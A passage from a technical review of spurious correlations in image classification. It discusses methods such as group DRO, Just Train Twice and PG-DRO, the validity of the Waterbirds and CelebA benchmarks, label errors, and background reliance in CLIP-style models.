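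Wanting a classifier to work like human vision is a reason to let it use the background, since birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds. Xiao and colleagues note that people also rely on the setting when an object is blurred. Bell and Wang question whether imitating people is the right goal, because human vision varies between cultures and developers often want systems that outperform people.

Generalisability is the stability view, so by this criterion, whether a classifier should ignore the water depends on which new data the developer has in mind. Bell and Wang mainly complain that researchers rarely specify this.

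Harm can be a reason to ignore even a stable correlation. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so words that name these groups are correlated with toxic comments. Bell and Wang regard this correlation as real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also block harmless comments. When Khani and Liang hid such words from a classifier, its accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing the word "gay" and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is, so neither the causal view nor the stability view can settle it.

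### Which facts about a deployment would settle the question

Whether a classifier should ignore the background depends mostly on how often the usual pairing of bird and background will hold where people use the classifier. For the blurred bird, using the background improves accuracy only if more than 87% of such birds are on their usual background. A developer can estimate this share by labelling a sample of pictures from the new site, but not from the classifier's accuracy on the original collection. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model with the best average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

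The developer also needs to know how often the object is hard to recognise. A classifier that ignores the background loses little accuracy on sharp close-ups of birds and is protected against a change of setting. But it may have little information left to use when the birds are distant and in fog, and the developer should consider letting it abstain.

Which pictures are affected can depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that missing a waterbird is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The classifier should then answer "waterbird" whenever the chance of one is above 1 in 11, or 9%. For the blurred bird on water, the chance is 74% using the background and 13% ignoring it, so the answer is "waterbird" either way. If the same bird is on land, the training frequencies give a 0.8% chance of a waterbird, while ignoring the background still gives 13%. A classifier that uses the background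 would therefore miss blurred waterbirds on land.

Whether a classifier should ignore the background can depend on its purpose, even if the correlation is stable. The lake is useful evidence when park staff want a quick count of the ducks on it. But ecologists studying whether waterbirds are moving inland need a classifier that ignores habitat, even if it makes more errors on average, because one that uses the background will tend to label inland waterbirds as landbirds and hide the change.

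## Whether label-attribute groups capture the problem

The usual way to check that a classifier ignores a spurious attribute such as habitat is to measure its accuracy on each group, defined by a pair of label and attribute. This check is only as reliable as the choice of groups, and researchers have found several ways that choice can go wrong.

### What the pairs offer

The pairs turn a general suspicion about the background into four numbers that anybody can measure. Liu and colleagues report them for a network with standard training on Waterbirds: 99.3% accuracy for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. A developer can use these numbers to predict the accuracy on a new collection in which each group g has the share q_g:

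$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{g} q_g\,\text{acc}_g$$

In a city park, 40% of the birds might be waterbirds on land, 40% landbirds on land, 10% waterbirds on water, and 10% landbirds on water. The predicted accuracy is then 86%, compared with 97% on the training mix. No mix of the four groups would give a predicted accuracy below 72.6%.

The pairs also give training some prior knowledge. CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO does not use groups. It minimises the average loss on the fraction α of training pictures that currently have the highest loss. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest group, this average is at least as high as the loss on any group, including groups that nobody has thought of.

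CVaR DRO gives extra weight to the highest-loss pictures instead of relying on four named groups. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. At its best setting, α = 0.2, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss pictures, a share that kept changing during training, so most of the extra weight went to pictures from the other groups.

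The prediction formula works only under four conditions. Somebody must know the attribute of each picture, each picture must have only one value for that attribute, the pictures within a group must stay alike, and no other attribute can matter.

### When nobody has labelled the attribute

In Waterbirds, the background labels cost nothing. In a collection of online comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic group that each comment mentions. Just Train Twice, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this work on the training set:

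1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of epochs, then collect the training pictures that it gets wrong. These form the error set E.
2. Train a new network on all the pictures, counting each picture in E λ times:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

If the initial network relies on the background, many of its errors will be on birds with unusual backgrounds, so the new network is trained with more weight on those birds. The initial training has to stop before the network fits every training picture, or the error set E will be empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, which closes three quarters of the gap to group DRO.

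The error set is more mixed than this explanation suggests. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but the rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that it held about 257 pictures in total, including about 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water. More than half of the errors were therefore birds on their usual background. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because waterbirds are the rarer label.

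These majority-group birds were useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every picture in the set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. Changing the mix of groups mattered much more than changing the individual pictures, which supports grouping by label-attribute pairs. However, the swap is a weak test for waterbirds on land, because the set already contained nearly all of them.

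Just Train Twice still needs group labels in the validation set to choose λ and the stopping point. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds, and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Choosing by the average favoured longer training and weaker regularisation. With only 119 labelled validation pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. A random sample of 119 would include about 13 waterbirds on land.

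### Finding the groups without any group labels

Garg and colleagues (2026) also validate without group labels. Their method, neural classification trees, assigns each training image that the network classifies correctly to an "easy" branch of its class, and each misclassified image to a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch along with the class, and further rounds can split the branches again. The lowest validation accuracy among the groups the method has found determines when splitting stops.

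On Waterbirds, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. It sent 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land to the hard branch of their class, and kept about 90% of each majority group in the easy branch. But a hard branch can still consist mostly of majority birds, which Garg and colleagues warn can happen when classes are severely imbalanced. At the sizes of the training groups, the landbird hard branch would contain about 150 landbirds on water (82% of that group) and about 270 landbirds on land (8% of that group).

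They also derive how many minority pictures to expect among the errors. Let ρ be the share of pictures with the usual pairing. Suppose the network's answer follows the attribute except in a share ε of the pictures, and that ε is the same in every group. Then the minority share of the errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%. In the error set of Just Train Twice, the figure was only about 46%. That set came from a different network, but it shows how far label imbalance can move the result away from the formula. The method also assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the object. On handwritten digits where the problem was one rare digit, it did no better than standard training (93.7% against 93.9%).

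### When only some group labels exist

Many datasets fall between these extremes, for example because some people decline to state their gender or ethnicity. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, avoid guessing each person's group because guessing could harm the person if wrong and violate their privacy if right. Their method, Worst-off DRO, trains against whichever assignment of the unlabelled examples to groups gives the highest worst-group loss. It allows only assignments that keep each group's share within a tolerance ε of its known or estimated value.

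If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is never lower than the group DRO loss with complete labels, so reducing it also pushes down a ceiling on the loss that matters. When the true shares are known, Lokhande and colleagues prove that the true assignment is included with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$$

where N is the number of training examples. For a set the size of Waterbirds, a tolerance of 2 percentage points gives at least 96%. But waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so with that tolerance the method could leave the group almost empty. With a tolerance of 1.2 points, the formula guarantees only about 50%. The guarantee is therefore of little use for very small groups, though the actual probability may be higher.

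The shares usually have to be estimated from the labelled examples, which assumes that labels are missing at random. This assumption may fail in the cases that motivate the method, if members of a minority are more likely to withhold their group. A larger tolerance helps but loosens the ceiling. Lokhande and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy for minority groups on three image datasets and one tabular dataset while preserving overall accuracy.

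If privacy is not a concern, a small labelled set can also be used to train a second network to predict the attribute of every other picture. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) does this with the validation set. The table compares where these and some related methods need group labels. Correct-N-Contrast trains the network to give similar features to pictures of one class that seem to have different attributes. GEORGE clusters the features of a standard network, and ExMap clusters heatmaps of its predictions.

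| Method | Pictures that need group labels | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% |
| Worst-off DRO | Part of the training set | – |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Validation | 88.5% |
| Environment inference | Validation | 87.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% |
| Probabilistic groups | Validation | 91.0% |
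| Standard training | None | 63.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% |

Ghosal and Li report the accuracy for probabilistic groups. The other accuracies are from Garg and colleagues, who copied most of them from earlier papers. Small differences mean little, because tuning differed between papers. For environment inference, Ghosal and Li list 78.7%, while Garg and colleagues list 87.3%.

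The results for ExMap and neural classification trees show that training on this dataset does not require group labels, but developers still need groups for evaluation, because measuring worst-group accuracy takes a background label for every test picture. Missing labels are therefore a practical obstacle rather than a sign that label-attribute pairs are the wrong groups.

### When the attribute is ambiguous

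A photograph of a lake often includes the trees on its shore. Ghosal and Li show Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds contain both land and water, although each picture has only one background label. Group DRO counts a picture of a landbird in front of such a scene as a full member of one group, even though it also resembles pictures in the other.

Their method, PG-DRO, splits the picture's membership instead. The attribute predictor gives each picture x a probability for each background. For a group g = (y, a), the membership Q_g(x) is the probability of background a if y is the picture's label, and zero otherwise. If the predictor gives a landbird's background a 60% chance of being water, the picture counts as 0.6 of a landbird on water and 0.4 of a landbird on land. Training then minimises

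$$\max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_g(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}}\right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_g(x_i)$$

The last term inside the brackets is the adjustment for small groups from the 2019 work on group DRO, except that group sizes can be fractional. If every membership is 0 or 1, the method is the same as group DRO with that adjustment.

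To isolate the effect of the fractions, Ghosal and Li used the output of one predictor both as probabilities and as single labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| How the predictor was trained | Waterbirds, single labels | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, single labels | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation labels | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of validation labels | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
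| Validation labels and unlabelled pictures | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 5% of validation labels and unlabelled pictures | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| No group labels | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Probabilities were better in nine of the ten comparisons and equal in the other, but the gains may have little to do with mixed scenes. A probability of 0.6 can mean that a scene is part water and part land, or that the predictor is uncertain about a scene that a person would find obvious. The gains on CelebA, where the attribute is gender, fit the second explanation better. So does a test on artificial data, in which the predictor was uncertain about minority examples and often assigned them to the wrong group when it had to output a single group.

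PG-DRO scored 91.0% on Waterbirds, against 90.7% for group DRO with the dataset's own background labels, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. If mixed scenes were a serious problem in Waterbirds, PG-DRO should have had a clear lead here too. Fractional membership is therefore useful when a network supplies the attribute labels. The worst-group score still counts every test picture in only one group, so a developer whose pictures are often ambiguous should score the ambiguous ones separately.

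### When the mix inside a group changes

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests a change of species within a group by rearranging the rarest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land. In this group, the new training images show only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, and the new test images show only seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans. The network can still learn what seabirds look like from training images over water, but no training image shows a seabird on land.

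The experiment also used corrected labels for three species that the original dataset wrongly lists as waterbirds, so differences between results on the two datasets reflect both the shift and the cleaner labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies on both datasets, averaged over three runs. LISA mixes pairs of training images, and PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.

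| Method | Original labels, no shift | Corrected labels, no shift | Corrected labels, species shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.2% | – | 79.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% | – | 89.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | – | 84.4% |
| The paper's own method | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

With corrected labels, group DRO dropped 2.4 points under the species shift and the paper's own method dropped 1.4. Measured against their results with the original labels, LISA dropped 10.1 points, PDE 5.9 and last-layer retraining 1.0. These three figures probably understate the effect of the shift, since correcting the labels raised the other two methods by about four points. The paper's description of existing methods as collapsing under such shifts is too strong for group DRO on Waterbirds.

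It is a fairer description of the results on CelebA. None of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for Group DRO, from 91.0% to 56.3% for PDE, and from 90.4% to 72.1% for the paper's method. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but drops of this size are unlikely to be noise. A model's accuracy on blond men is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on blond men with glasses.

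The paper's method prepares for such changes by allowing the pictures in each group to vary. At each step, it moves a picture's features in the direction that raises the loss, up to a maximum distance of

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and ε is a constant that the developer tunes. It then trains on the altered features, with the changing group weights of group DRO. Smaller groups get a larger allowance because their few pictures are less likely to represent the whole group. For the original Waterbirds groups, the allowance for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land.

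This extends the label-attribute pairs rather than replacing them, since every distance is measured within a group. It protects against moderate changes in the features the network has learned, but the results on glasses suggest that a larger change can still do considerable harm.

### When there are several attributes

Glasses are also an attribute, so a developer could have included them in the groups from the start. But with two labels, k two-valued attributes make 2^(k+1) groups. One attribute makes four groups, five make 64 and ten make 2,048. In Waterbirds, adding four such attributes to the background would spread the 56 waterbirds on land over 16 groups, an average of 3.5 pictures each. CelebA is large enough for such a test because its training set is 34 times the size.

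An appendix to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports an experiment on the CelebA blond-hair task in which group DRO received five other attributes instead of gender: lipstick, which is related to gender, and four distractors (glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). The network trained on all 64 combinations of these attributes and hair colour. The evaluation used the four original groups, defined by hair colour and gender.

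| Training, with a strong penalty on large parameters | Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.8% |
| Group DRO with 64 groups, without gender | 78.9% |
| Group DRO with four groups, using gender | 86.7% |

The inexact groups kept 84% of the gain over standard training, which is encouraging for developers who suspect an attribute but cannot label it exactly. One reason to expect some success is that any group made by merging several of the 64 is a mixture of them, so its loss cannot exceed the highest loss among the 64. The groups defined by gender are not exact mixtures, since lipstick is only a stand-in for gender.

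The test replaced the attribute and added the distractors at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused the 7.8-point drop. The list also included a good proxy for the attribute that mattered. If it had contained only glasses, smiles, chins and face shapes, group DRO would have had much less information about that attribute.

Attributes can also overlap. Liu and colleagues used a set of online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic, with mentions of eight demographic identities as the attributes. A comment can mention several identities, so the 16 groups used for scoring overlap, and group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups. They instead trained group DRO on four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentioned any of the identities. Its accuracy on the worst of the 16 groups was 69.9%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. Training on coarse groups thus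 improved accuracy on the finer test groups, although balancing the two labels worked about as well.

A more serious problem arises when developers control one attribute and overlook another. In UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, the background and a second object in the scene are both shortcuts for telling city cars from country cars. Reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the other. Khani and Liang found the same effect on a small scale in their CelebA experiment, where a network without the hair-colour input became more sensitive to earrings.

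Scores on pairs of car and background can hide a network's reliance on the second object. Suppose the object matches the type of car in 95% of both the training and test pictures, whatever the background. A network that uses only the object is then 95% accurate on all four pairs, so its worst-group accuracy looks excellent. If the developer also splits each pair by the object, the network scores 0% on four of the eight groups, but the developer could not tell from the original four scores that this split was needed.

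Some researchers instead use fewer distinctions. They may group satellite images by region alone, for example, and report the accuracy in the worst region. This suits a concern that a classifier works badly in parts of the world with few training pictures. It also keeps the groups large, since pairing 60 types of land use with five regions would make 300 groups. But the average for a region can hide errors on a type of building that is rare there but common elsewhere, as the average over all birds on water hid errors on the landbirds among them.

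### What would show that pairs are enough

Researchers could use the prediction formula to test whether the label-attribute groups capture the problem. They would train a classifier, measure its accuracy on each group, and collect pictures from several new places. They would then label those pictures by group, predict the accuracy at each place from its mix of groups, and compare the prediction with the measured accuracy. If the groups capture the problem, the two should agree within sampling error at every place. An accuracy clearly below that of the worst group would be evidence that they don't, because no mixture of the original groups could produce it.

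A match in overall accuracy could still come from errors that cancel, so the researchers should also look inside the groups. For a further attribute b, such as the species, the time of day or a second object, the pairs are sufficient if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid y, a, b) = P(\text{correct} \mid y, a)$$

for every value of b. People who did not build the classifier should choose these attributes, since its developers will probably think of the ones they have already controlled. With 400 pictures for each combination and an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way.

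The CelebA classifiers fail this test for glasses. On Waterbirds, group DRO comes much closer to passing it for species, with 94.1% before the shift and 91.7% after. Whether label-attribute groups capture the problem therefore depends on the dataset and on which attribute changes. Passing the test for species would not show that a classifier also passes it for lighting or pose.

Label-attribute pairs could be enough for training even if testing needs finer groups. The 64-group experiment compared networks trained with four groups and with 64, but scored both only on the original four. Scoring both on the finer groups would show whether the extra distinctions improve accuracy for people whom training with pairs serves poorly. CelebA's test set is too small for this, because it has only 180 blond men to divide among 32 combinations of the five attributes.

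## What a Waterbirds score measures

Wrong labels, the rarity of waterbirds and the choice of training settings all affect worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, sometimes by more than the gap between two published methods. A score above 90% is therefore not enough to show that the network has stopped using the background, though papers often treat it as evidence of this.

### Three tests of a benchmark

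In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun ask whether the common datasets are fit to compare training methods at all. They propose three properties that a dataset needs for this purpose:

- *ERM failure*: a network with standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*: different training methods should reach different worst-group accuracies.
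- *Convergent validity*: the dataset should rank methods much as similar datasets do, and less like dissimilar ones.

They measure the first property by the standard deviation of a standard network's accuracies across groups, and the second by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 training methods. The third requires a way to tell which datasets are similar, so they introduce a statistic called K.

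K is meant to capture how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. This depends on how often label and attribute go together, but also on how easily a network can learn each of them. Mutual information, a standard measure of association, covers only the first part. It would stay the same if somebody replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise, although no network could then use the background. K instead compares two trained networks on the worst test group:

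$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

X and Y are the pictures and labels of that group. M_ERM is a network trained in the standard way, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with each picture weighted in inverse proportion to its group's size. K is close to zero if the extra weight on rare groups makes no difference, and high if it helps a lot. If the logarithm is natural and K is an average over pictures, a K of 1.32 means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the standard network gives it.

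Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the pairing of bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. The table gives their results for five datasets.

| Dataset | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
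| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

A higher value in the last column means that a dataset's agreement with the others falls faster as the difference in K grows. Waterbirds and Citybirds, its copy with urban and rural scenes, have the highest values of the 11 datasets compared. This may be partly because the two have the same birds, group sizes and K, so each is compared with a similar dataset that is likely to agree with it.

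K is near zero for ImageNet-9, although Xiao and colleagues found that networks do use the backgrounds there. The version in this comparison has no background labels, so the training methods use the class labels as groups. Reweighting the classes leaves the link between class and background unchanged, so K would be close to zero however much a network relied on that link. K cannot detect an attribute that nobody has labelled, but its near-zero value is still a good reason not to compare group-based methods on ImageNet-9.

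K also assumes that reweighting is a reasonable remedy. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, K is −0.15, even though group DRO beat standard training there by 11 points in 2019. Simple upweighting did slightly worse than standard training in the same comparison. Such cases may be rare, since Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun recomputed K with group DRO in place of reweighting and found that the two versions had a correlation of 0.97.

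### Which method comes first

In their paper, the top method on Waterbirds differs between the opening figure and a later table. Last-layer retraining ranks first in the figure, which uses scores from an earlier comparison called SubpopBench. LISA ranks first, with 86.98%, in the table, which is apparently based on new training runs with the same procedure.

The opening figure also shows that results on Waterbirds and NICO++ are negatively correlated across methods. NICO++ contains photographs of common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water and dim light. Last-layer retraining ranks first on Waterbirds in those scores and second from last on NICO++. But the K of NICO++ is −0.47, which means the reweighted network did worse on its worst group than the standard one. Something other than a spurious correlation seems to make NICO++ hard, and there is no reason to expect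 methods to rank alike on datasets that pose different problems.

Citybirds is a fairer check because it differs from Waterbirds only in its scenery. LISA, the best method on Waterbirds, reached 88.52% on Citybirds, behind both group DRO (89.46%) and reweighting (90.50%).

Chance could easily explain this. On Waterbirds, LISA led group DRO by only 2.2 points. If the worst group has 642 test pictures and a network classifies 87% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than this because all methods use the same test pictures, but variation between training runs adds uncertainty. The order of the top methods in a Waterbirds ranking is therefore weak evidence about which is best. The three tests also concern only the ranking of methods, so even a dataset that passes all of them doesn't show that the top-ranked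 method ignores the background.

### Mislabelled birds

Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbird species labeled as waterbirds and attributed the errors to similar species names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists three such species: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. The errors probably came from searching species names for words on the waterbird list, since "western" and "eastern" both contain "tern".

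CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so the three species should supply about 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. A network that recognised every bird correctly and had not learned the labelling mistake would then score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. It could score higher only by learning to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds, which training on these labels encourages.

These label errors also make a network look more reliant on the background than it is. Because meadowlarks are mislabeled as waterbirds, a network that calls one in a forest a landbird is marked wrong on a waterbird on land. If the network calls a meadowlark on a lake a waterbird because of the lake, the test counts the answer as correct. Both cases widen the measured accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

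Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found a second fault. Some background scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could show both kinds. They removed such pictures by hand, corrected the species labels and trained three kinds of network on the result. Their method, MaskTune, trains a network in the standard way, uses heatmaps to find the regions that contributed most to its answers, and covers those regions. It then trains the network for one more epoch on the covered pictures, so that the network has to rely on other cues.

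| Training on the corrected dataset | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 94.4% |

They attribute the rise in standard training's worst-group accuracy, from 60% in 2019 to 80.8%, to the corrections. The corrections are unlikely to account for most of it. In the paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets, correcting the three species raised group DRO's score by only 3.5 points, and Liu and colleagues had already reported 72.6% for standard training without any corrections. Removing the stray birds may have helped further, but nobody has tested the two corrections separately with the training settings held fixed.

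### A rare class on a rare background

Waterbirds on land are in the rarer class and on that class's rarer background, so a low score on them can come from reliance on the background, a general tendency to answer "landbird", or both. In the standard network of Liu and colleagues, the background affected accuracy far more than the class imbalance did. Accuracy was 26.0 points lower on the unusual background for landbirds and 23.7 points lower for waterbirds. Averaged over the two backgrounds, it was 86.3% for landbirds and 84.5% for waterbirds, a difference of less than 2 points.

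The Animals vs. Plants dataset serves as a control because it has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but a simple classifier could recognise its attribute, the continent, no better than chance. Under standard training, accuracy still varied across groups, with a standard deviation of 6.47 points, about half the figure for Waterbirds. So unequal group sizes can produce a sizeable gap without any usable spurious attribute. The tasks differ in other ways, so it would be wrong to subtract one figure from the other.

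Class imbalance also makes it easy for a method to raise its score. Suppose a network adds the evidence from the bird and the background into one number and answers "waterbird" when the total is above a threshold. The bird contributes 1.5 on average for waterbirds and −1.5 for landbirds, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A water background adds 0.4 and a land background subtracts 0.4. The table shows the accuracies with a threshold that favours the common class and with a neutral one.

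| Group | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 95.5% | 86.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 90.3% | 97.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.1% | 86.4% |

Moving the threshold raises worst-group accuracy by 17 points without changing the background's influence on the total. A method that gives waterbirds more weight in training could improve its score in the same way. Researchers who claim that a method reduces reliance on the background should therefore compare it with one that only balances the two classes.

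### Why standard training has so many scores

Published worst-group accuracies for standard training on Waterbirds range from 60.0%, in the 2019 paper on group DRO, to over 80%. The paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets gives 62.6%, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* gives 74.9%. A new method that reaches 80% would look like a large advance over 60.0% but only a modest one over 74.9%.

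Standard training has no fixed score because the result depends on the length of training, the strength of the penalty on large parameters and how images are altered during training. In the 2019 experiments, changing only the first two moved worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points but the weighted average by less than 4, so the average is little help in choosing among such networks.

Group labels in the validation set make it much easier to choose between networks. A developer can train many and keep the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, without using group labels in training. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun point to two earlier benchmark studies, including the one by Joshi and colleagues, in which standard training became surprisingly robust with enough tuning.

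Methods presented as working without group labels can depend even more on whether they are tuned with group labels. In the CelebA results that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues collected, a method called Learning from Failure had a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% when tuned with group labels and 24.4% without them. MaskTune reached 78.0% without group labels in either training or tuning.

The selection rule does not explain every difference. The paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets reports choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy, yet its figure for standard training is 12 points lower than the one in the background-swapping paper, which used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. Plain accuracy on the evenly split Waterbirds validation set also partly reflects background use, since a network that used only the background would score 50% there, but 95% on pictures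 held back at random from the training set. To imitate a developer who knows nothing about the groups, researchers would have to tune on pictures split in the same ratio as the training set.

Tuning also adds noise. If a network is 85% accurate on the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. SubpopBench's procedure tries 16 random combinations of settings and keeps the one with the best worst-group result, but that combination can easily have won by luck. Rerunning it with new random seeds shows how much training varies, but not whether a second search would have chosen the same settings.

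### Models that match pictures with text

CLIP and similar models can classify Waterbirds pictures without training on the dataset, an approach called zero-shot classification. They convert a picture and several captions, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into lists of numbers called embeddings, and choose the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The table gives worst-group accuracies from two 2026 papers, before and after each paper's correction.

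| Model | Zero-shot | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 75.1% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 81.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 75.1% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 73.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION data | 51.3% | 72.1% |

The figures for SigLIP 2 and the LAION model come from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. The others come from *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its uncorrected results for ALIGN and AltCLIP come from an earlier paper. High average accuracy can hide the problem here too, as with AltCLIP, which averaged 90.1%.

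None of these models learned the 95% pairing from the Waterbirds training set, so their errors must have another source, possibly links between birds and habitats in their original training images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found good evidence that the background matters. In the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, the caption "a photo of a waterbird" was closer, on average, to images of landbirds on water than to images of waterbirds on land.

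But a zero-shot score also depends on vocabulary, since the model must match a puffin to "waterbird" and a sparrow to "landbird". More specific descriptions of the birds consistently raised worst-group accuracy in one version of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' method. The background-swapping paper reports that a CLIP model with a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds reached 80% to 92% on Spawrious, where the labels are familiar dog breeds. It attributes the higher Spawrious scores to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to weaker links between breeds and backgrounds.

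Hasanebrahimi and colleagues correct CLIP by checking whether a picture looks typical of a group. For each group g, they take the similarity s_g between the picture and a caption that names both bird and background, and divide it by a measure of how isolated the picture is from examples of that group:

$$\tilde{s}_g = \frac{s_g}{(D_g + \varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

D_g is larger when the picture lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours in the group. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and the small number ε keeps the division stable. The model then chooses the label with the highest corrected score, also counting an average over backgrounds.

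The correction leaves the network's parameters unchanged but uses 56 reference pictures from each group. For waterbirds on land, that is every training picture. A second version infers the background of each reference picture instead of using its label, and worst-group accuracy falls from 83.3% to 79.8% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 81.3% to 56.2% for AltCLIP. The paper therefore uses "zero-shot" to mean without retraining, even though the method uses information about the Waterbirds groups.

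In the background-swapping paper, Qwen3-VL, a model from 2025, reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and scored considerably lower without the instruction. This suggests that the model can partly control its use of the background. Even with the instruction, it scored below the paper's small network with standard training, which reached 74.9%. Newer models may do better.

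### Above 90% without minority groups

Many methods fail when the training set contains only the usual pairings of bird and background. In the background-swapping paper, last-layer retraining falls from 90.7% to 15.1% in this setting. Two methods from 2026 still exceed 90% in it.

The first, from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, is background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP). Zaazou and Thomas cut out objects and paste each one onto many random scenes. A fixed copy of CLIP or SigLIP 2 converts these composites into embeddings, and their average becomes the object's *anchor*. If an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the scene, averaging keeps the first and blurs the second. They then train the model f to give every new composite x of the object an embedding that points in the same direction as its anchor **a**:

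$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{f(x)^\top \mathbf{a}}{\|f(x)\|\,\|\mathbf{a}\|}$$

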